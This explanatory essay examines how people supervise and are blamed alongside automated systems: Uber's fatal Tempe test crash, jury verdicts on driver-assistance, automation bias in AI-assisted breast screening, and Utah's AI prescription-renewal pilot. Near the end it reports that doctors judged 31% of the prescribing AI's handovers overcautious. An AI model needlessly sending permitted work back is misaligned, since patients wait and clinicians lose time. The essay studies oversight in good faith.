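Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other recorded the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler. It gave both jobs to the driver, which let Uber put more cars on the road. Vasquez had begun training for the second seat, but in October Uber switched her to working alone at the wheel. By the night of the crash she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

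A camera in the cabin showed that the backup driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console while the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The final glance began six seconds before the impact, and she looked up about one second before it. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

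Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she looked at Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee. She pleaded guilty before a trial could test this explanation. If it was true, she was still distracted, but partly by messages from her employer.

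The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a test at the scene, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer's task was easier than Vasquez's, because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for. Even so, nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds.

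A second employee might have seen her. If that person had also looked away 34% of the time, independently of the driver, both would have been looking away for

0.34 × 0.34 = 0.12

or 12% of the time. The real benefit might have been smaller, since the second employee also had a laptop to look at. It might equally have been larger, because people are less likely to watch television at work with a colleague sitting beside them.

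Vasquez broke Uber's rules by using a phone, and Arizona law bans drivers from watching video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other safety drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors seldom checked the cabin videos unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

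### Why people watch machines badly

People find it difficult to watch for rare events even when they are trying. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each half-hour after that.

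Watching the road is not always enough either. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported experiments in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can detect someone watching television, but not this kind of misplaced trust.

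The NTSB reviewed research from aviation, shipping and industry that found people are more likely to miss a system's failures when they are rare. The agency calls this automation complacency. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion over one's own evidence. Improving a self-driving car's software means the test driver has to intervene less often, but it may also make the driver less likely to intervene when necessary.

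Vasquez could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was handing back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. But the alarm for the crash itself came only 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm one second earlier, when the software began suppressing braking, would still have been too late for someone who needed three seconds to respond.

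The research does not fully excuse her. The programme began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had not gradually lost concentration during a long drive. She may well have learned from 73 earlier trips that she could get away with it, which would also be a form of complacency. But putting on a television programme is a choice, not an honest error like letting one's mind wander while trying to watch the road. The NTSB blurred this difference by describing her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

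### Finding the cause and punishing the driver

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said that contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

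The order of these findings matters because the public may take "probable cause" to mean the guilty party, although the NTSB does not assign legal blame and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A different order would also have been reasonable, since Uber's decisions left only Vasquez to catch the software's error, and she missed it that night because she was not paying attention.

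Prosecutors cleared Uber before deciding whether to charge the driver. The local county attorney had previously worked with Uber, so the case went to a neighbouring county. Its attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons. She returned the case for further investigation of the driver and advised getting an expert to work out what someone in the driver's seat should have been able to see. The NTSB adopted its final report, which criticised Uber's safety culture, eight months later.

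Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had decided to leave her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

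Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state eight days after the crash. Uber could pay a settlement or move its tests elsewhere, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

Uber also had to correct the faults. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The company limited the new tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

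These changes show that better safeguards were available, and some required no new technology. Uber had used two-person crews before and already owned cabin cameras. The radar conflict with Volvo's system was harder to fix, but engineers solved it within nine months by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can serve a similar purpose as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

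One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed to know, and other readings suggested there was too much water. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Elish argues that two of the three pilots had little practice at flying by hand because they had spent years monitoring the autopilot.

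Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses to patients in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known anything was wrong, because the display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. This suggests operators are most likely to take the blame after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which they seemed able to intervene.

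The Tempe crash fits that description. Video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping played repeatedly on television. Within about a week, before anyone had a full account of what the software had done, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

The case against calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is that she had real control. She could have braked in time, and she knew she was not allowed to use a phone. Her position was very different from that of a pilot who misunderstands many contradictory alarms. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, when it was still uncertain whether Vasquez had been watching her phone or the car's tablet. The later evidence makes her look considerably more responsible.

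But Vasquez's few seconds of control over the car did not give her control over the system. Uber decided to remove the second employee, disable Volvo's automatic braking and leave the cabin videos unchecked, and each decision made the car more dependent on her attention. Some blame was fair, because she had made a bad choice. The moral crumple zone is the gap between her share of control and her share of the punishment, which was larger because nobody else was punished in the criminal case.

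Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, and they criticise AI developers for pushing the control of risk down to operators and users. The Tempe car reported no sensor or system failure, and its software followed its design. Kroll and colleagues also recommend assuming that the people who run a system generally act in good faith. This is a sensible starting point for an investigation, but it is hard to maintain about someone who streamed television while supervising a test car. An employer can expect some people to break a tedious rule without believing they are right to do so.

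Elish noted that Google had stopped relying on drivers to take over in difficult situations because it could not make the handover work reliably. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, removed the safety driver, who could get bored, but its remote assistance staff could be blamed instead.

### How observers divide the blame

Blame may fall on the driver partly because of how people judge shared errors. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments by a team that included Iyad Rahwan, who directs a research centre there. Participants read about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less.

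The first result suggests that people don't simply excuse machines, since they blamed the machine when it alone erred. They blamed it less when a human was also at fault, a situation that a company makes possible by putting a safety driver in a car. Rahwan warned that courts might show manufacturers the same leniency, and suggested that top-down regulation might be needed to correct it.

In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people consider how hard it is to take over from a machine when they assign blame. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. Telling the public about declining vigilance may therefore change what people believe about drivers but have little effect on whom they blame.

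These experiments used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, and their participants did not have to agree on a verdict. In court, jurors hear expert witnesses, see internal documents and may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. They might judge a manufacturer more harshly once they know what choices it made.

### The Tesla verdict of 2025

A jury in Miami did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame because he had looked away with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads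 it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 = 42.6

or $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's bill to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

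Like the participants in the experiments, the jurors put most of the fault on the human driver, McGee. But they also found Tesla partly at fault, and with punitive damages, Tesla owed nearly three times McGee's share of the compensation.

The comparison with Tempe has limits. McGee was a customer, while Vasquez was an employee whose job was to watch the road. A civil jury can also divide fault into percentages and make a company pay, whereas the Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether Uber and Vasquez had committed crimes. Because Uber settled, no jury had to divide the fault for Herzberg's death between the company and Vasquez.

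## AI in breast cancer screening: what two different readers miss

Breast cancer screening gives better evidence than driving about how often a person and an AI system miss the same thing. Radiologists who use AI in screening examine the same X-rays as the software and form their own opinions, whereas a safety driver in a self-driving car has almost nothing to do until the software fails.

### Why two radiologists read each scan

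European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), so that one can find a cancer the other missed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that in Germany the two read independently. If either sees something suspicious, they confer with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In southern Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, which makes the two readings less independent. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading in Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so the second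 radiologist probably accounts for a little under a tenth of them.

Many cancers escape both radiologists. Interval cancers are those that appear after a clear screening and before the next one. They make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the screening, and others are present but do not show up on a mammogram, especially in dense breasts. The rest are visible, but the radiologists miss them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37 of them, or 31%. That figure may overstate how many the original readers could have been expected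 to find, since faint signs are easier to see when one knows that a cancer followed.

A radiologist can miss a visible tumour through a slip of attention, by overlooking it, or through a mistake, by seeing it and judging it harmless. Both errors are more likely because cancer is rare. A radiologist may read hundreds of scans a week, nearly all of them normal, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, as the Harvard professor Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People who supervise reliable software become less vigilant in the same way.

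### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial randomly assigned half the women to standard double reading and half to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the scan without the marks first. They were told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The software failed to process scans for 342 women, and two radiologists read those scans in the usual way.

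*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers that appeared over the next two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
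|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial was mainly designed to check that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. Their rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range of 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial showed that the AI-supported method met this safety standard, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

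Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers barely fall. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table work out to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or later, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years sooner is valuable, but finding one that would never have caused harm only leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found some reassurance in the types of cancer, since most of the extra ones were small invasive tumours and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread within the breast. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer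 nor overdiagnosis, so AI's effect on them is unknown.

The trial also tested only one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. It did not test the AI on its own, because a radiologist read every scan and made every decision. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 244 cancers in the AI group, 36 of them in scans that had scored 9 or below, including six in scans that had scored 7 or below. A hospital that let the software clear scans scoring 7 or below would have missed those six, but its radiologists would have read about 5,000 fewer scans for each cancer missed. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, particularly when the screen already shows a low score.

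### Which cancers each reader misses

AI and radiologists miss somewhat different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 15 cancers that another commercial AI system had missed and at least one radiologist had caught, and 11 for which the reverse was true. The tumours the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the radiologists missed. With so few cases, size was the only clear difference. Fourteen other radiologists who examined the scans rated the cancers missed by radiologists as very visible more often than those missed by the AI (26% of ratings against 17%). If that difference is real, it would suggest that the radiologists missed larger tumours through inattention.

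In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that a third AI system also missed smaller tumours than radiologists did. The tumours it missed averaged 10 mm, while those that at least one of five radiologists missed averaged 16 mm.

The evidence on lobular cancer, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, is contradictory. In MASAI, screening found 31 lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other group, although chance could explain the gap. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, the AI alone found eight lobular cancers and the radiologists alone found one. Hospitals shouldn't assume AI is better or worse at finding this type until larger studies settle the question.

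The study of survivors gives a fuller picture of the overlap. It covered 309 cancers that had appeared in a woman's other breast and that the AI, the radiologists or both had found. Both found 205, the AI alone found 66, and the radiologists alone found 38. If their errors were independent, the number that both missed can be estimated as

66 × 38 / 205 = 12

If the two readers tended to miss the same cancers, the true number missed by both would be higher than an estimate that assumes their errors are independent. The performance of any pair of readers is hard to measure because, while cancers that only one reader finds are easy to count, those that both miss stay hidden until the woman develops symptoms or goes for her next screening.

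Few of the AI's errors looked bizarre. Two specialists reviewed 304 false alarms in the study by Sossavi and colleagues and found a recognisable trigger, such as harmless calcium deposits or a denser patch of tissue, in all but 23. The AI's misses are harder to explain, because a low score comes with no reasons, whereas a radiologist who missed a tumour can at least say whether they saw it.

### The arithmetic of two readers

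If a radiologist misses a share p of cancers and an AI system misses a share q, and their errors are independent, both miss p × q. With p at 20% and q at 30%, that is 6%. If their errors tend to coincide, the share is larger:

missed by both = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between their errors, a measure closely related to error consistency. It is 0 for independent errors and rises as the two readers miss more of the same cancers. If r is 0.3, for example, the pair misses

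0.06 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.183 = 0.115

or 11.5%, nearly twice as much as with independent errors. At an r of about 0.76, the highest possible for these two error rates, the AI misses every cancer that the radiologist misses and adds nothing.

Radpour (2026) uses the same error rates in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a February paper about AI in laboratory safety. Radpour criticises researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none reached 70% accuracy at spotting hazards, and argues that the important measure is how many hazards the person and the AI both miss. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, Radpour puts their joint failure rate at 6%, which is 14 percentage points lower than the researcher's alone.

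The 6% figure is correct only if the errors are independent. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors would reduce the benefit and calls for benchmarks to measure them, but leaves them out of the calculation. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would fall from 14 points to 8.5. That would still eliminate more than 40% of the researcher's misses, so Radpour is right that an AI with 70% accuracy can be useful, but the size of the benefit depends on the actual correlation, for which the paper has no figure.

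Screening data allow a rough estimate of that number. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of a commercial system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. If the errors were independent, the two percentages would be about equal. Suppose that 30% of cancers are interval cancers and that anything below the top score counts as a miss by the AI. The share that both miss is then 0.30 × 0.555, or 16.7%, and the AI's total share of misses is 21.2%. Solving the formula for r gives

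r = (0.167 − 0.30 × 0.212) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.212 × 0.788) = 0.55

With that correlation, Radpour's pair would miss about 16% and the gain would be only 4 points.

This estimate combines figures from different populations, and a top score is not the same as a decision to recall. It is also high because many interval cancers do not show on the mammogram, so any radiologist or AI system reading it will miss them. Upgrading the software apparently doesn't help much with these cancers. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers, so the newer one had improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Adding a different type of scan may make errors more independent than adding a different reader would. In a Dutch trial, inviting women with very dense breasts for an MRI scan halved their rate of interval cancers.

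### Settling disagreements

The formula counts a cancer as caught if either reader finds it. In practice, someone has to decide what to do when they disagree. Recalling every woman whom either reader finds suspicious would produce too many false alarms. In American data that Imaging Technology News (2025) reported, radiologists correctly cleared 93.3% of women without cancer, and an AI system cleared 86.3%. If their false alarms were independent, recalling on either one's suspicion would affect

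1 − 0.933 × 0.863 = 0.195

or 19.5% of healthy women, almost three times the radiologists' 6.7%. Radpour regards false alarms as mere friction compared with a missed hazard. In screening they mean anxiety, more tests and sometimes a biopsy, for far more women than have cancer.

So a radiologist has to judge the AI's alarms, and some of the gain depends on that judgement. Among 1,000 women with cancer, with the error rates above and an r of 0.3, both readers miss the same 115 cancers. The AI finds 85 that the radiologist misses, and the radiologist finds 185 that the AI misses. If the radiologist accepts 45 of the AI's 85 findings and rejects 40, the pair misses 155. But if the radiologist also drops 50 of the 185 because the AI didn't flag them, the pair misses 205, slightly more than the 200 the radiologist would have missed alone.

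The German study by Eisemann and colleagues shows how radiologists handle such disagreements in ordinary practice. It covered 461,818 women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the company that supplied it took part in the research. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software raised an alert. This happened 2,233 times. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer, though the other radiologist on the case might have caught some of these cancers anyway. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

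Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labelled normal. This is probably an undercount of the software's misses, because the radiologists could see the label from the start. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. The AI group as a whole still found 17.6% more cancers after the researchers adjusted for differences in who used the software and on which scans.

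To examine disagreements more closely, Sossavi and colleagues had four radiologists act as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. In 1,760 double readings, the second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, but dropped 13 that the first reader had found, all of them found by the AI. They were also about twice as likely to correct an error by the AI as one by a colleague. They seem to have been more sceptical of the AI in general, which helped them correct its errors but also led them to dismiss cancers it had found.

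### When the AI changes what the radiologist sees

Automation bias makes the two readers' errors coincide, because a radiologist who accepts the AI's wrong suggestion repeats its error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

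| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the very experienced group for more than 15 years, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared readers' results with right and wrong suggestions but didn't test them without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from differences between the mammograms. Rating a mammogram also requires a more exact answer than deciding whether to recall the patient.

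A British study avoided both problems. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a real commercial system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, which appeared in July 2026. The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

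These figures show what automation bias does to the arithmetic. Suppose again that an AI misses 30% of cancers. If radiologists miss 29% of those when they work alone, both miss

0.30 × 0.29 = 0.087

or 8.7% of all cancers. If they miss 61% of them when they can see the AI's output, the share rises to 18.3%. The software and the radiologists are the same in both cases, and the errors coincide more often only because the radiologists saw the AI's answer.

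The readers' gaze changed very little. They fixed their eyes on the scans 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. They may therefore have looked at many of the tumours and discounted them, much as some drivers on a test track watched an automated car approach an obstacle and did nothing. Surprisingly, the readers were more accurate with the AI's help even on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked. They were right about these 39% of the time with its help and 21% without it. In one example the marks carried scores of 35% or less, so perhaps the low scores reassured them.

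The study chose its cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60, far more often than in real screening. Its 32-point fall in sensitivity applies only to cancers that the AI misses, and readers can still do better overall if the AI is usually right. In an experiment described by the Radiological Society of North America, AI support made 12 radiologists more accurate and drew their eyes towards real tumours. Sánchez grades the benefit of AI in screening as demonstrated, at least in the settings tested, but grades the evidence of harm from relying on it as a signal from small or weaker studies. That seems right, but hospitals should still worry about the harm because it occurs in the cases where they most need a human reader.

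### Keeping the readers independent

The most direct remedy is to hide the AI's result until the radiologist has formed an opinion. The German software withheld its alerts until then but showed its "normal" label in advance. MASAI withheld the marks on the scan but not the risk score. Lång and colleagues chose to show the score early because they hoped it would make radiologists more cautious about high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The design worked well overall, but neither study compared showing the result early with showing it late, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

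Hospitals can keep the readings separate by treating the AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. The readings stay independent until the discussion, but this saves no reading time unless the AI then replaces one of the radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did.

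Telling people whether an opinion came from an AI or a person may also help. Sossavi and colleagues randomly varied whether second readers knew this about the first reader. Second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of all the cases they read when they knew, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Training looks less promising. Sánchez reviewed a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI.

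RSNA reported that Dratsch has suggested making sure radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. This could make them more careful, but the effect depends on what they expect others to blame them for.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors and read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed finding, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The missed finding was bleeding in the brain for one group and lung cancer for the other. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had examined the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. Each juror then decided whether the radiologist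 had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
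| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it, even though the radiologist's error was the same either way. An AI that also missed it made no clear difference to their judgments. Telling jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but lowered it only slightly in the lung cancer case.

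A radiologist who dismisses a warning arguably deserves some extra blame, having had a better chance to avoid the error than one who never received a warning. But the right response to a warning depends on how often such warnings are false, so jurors need the AI's error rate. Jurors also know that the abnormality was real, and this hindsight makes the AI's warning look more convincing than it did at the time. In the MASAI data for the first 80,000 women, only one in 14 scans with the top score led to a cancer diagnosis, and recalling all the other women to avoid lawsuits would harm them.

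Error rates can also mislead a jury. The 1% figure in the experiment makes the AI sound reliable, and jurors may have concluded that a finding it missed must have been very hard to see. In breast screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that cleared everyone without examining any scans would be wrong in only 0.6% of its "clear" results. Jurors would learn more from the share of cancers that the AI finds.

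The order of reading also affected the verdict in a follow-up that the same team published in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Hospitals therefore also have a legal reason to arrange independent readings, although reading scans twice takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

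Like the experiments on blame for car crashes, these studies used short written cases, so real trials may turn out differently. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. The jurors in these studies decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They could not assign a share of the fault to the AI's maker, as the Miami jury did to Tesla, or to the hospital that set the workload. For most scans in MASAI's AI group, the hospital had also removed the second radiologist who might have shared responsibility for a missed cancer.

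## Utah's AI prescription renewals: no clinician on each decision

Utah plans to let software approve many repeat prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one, whereas in breast screening a radiologist still reads every scan. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Seven months into the pilot, a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system was now prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", but that describes the last of three planned phases.

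### What the system may do

State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those rules and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, sets out the terms. It took effect in October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

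The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood tests, and the same memorandum proposes requiring blood tests before patients can renew apixaban, a blood thinner.

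A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then confirms how they take the drug and what it is for, says whether it is working, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, laboratory tests, allergies and symptoms.

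The system must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

Under the agreement, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Two news reports describe these phases differently. Fortune reported the company as saying that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, but the agreement counts patients across all categories. The list has nine categories, so 250 patients is an average of about 28 per category. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would check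 only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check all of them.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Legion, Nolla and August AI beside Doctronic in October.

### What the doctors thought of its decisions

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They thought 31% of the handovers were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

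Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information about 65 of them. It would hand over 280, of which doctors would consider 193 justified. On these figures, the AI recognised

193 / (193 + 65) = 0.75

or 75% of the cases in which a doctor saw a reason for caution.

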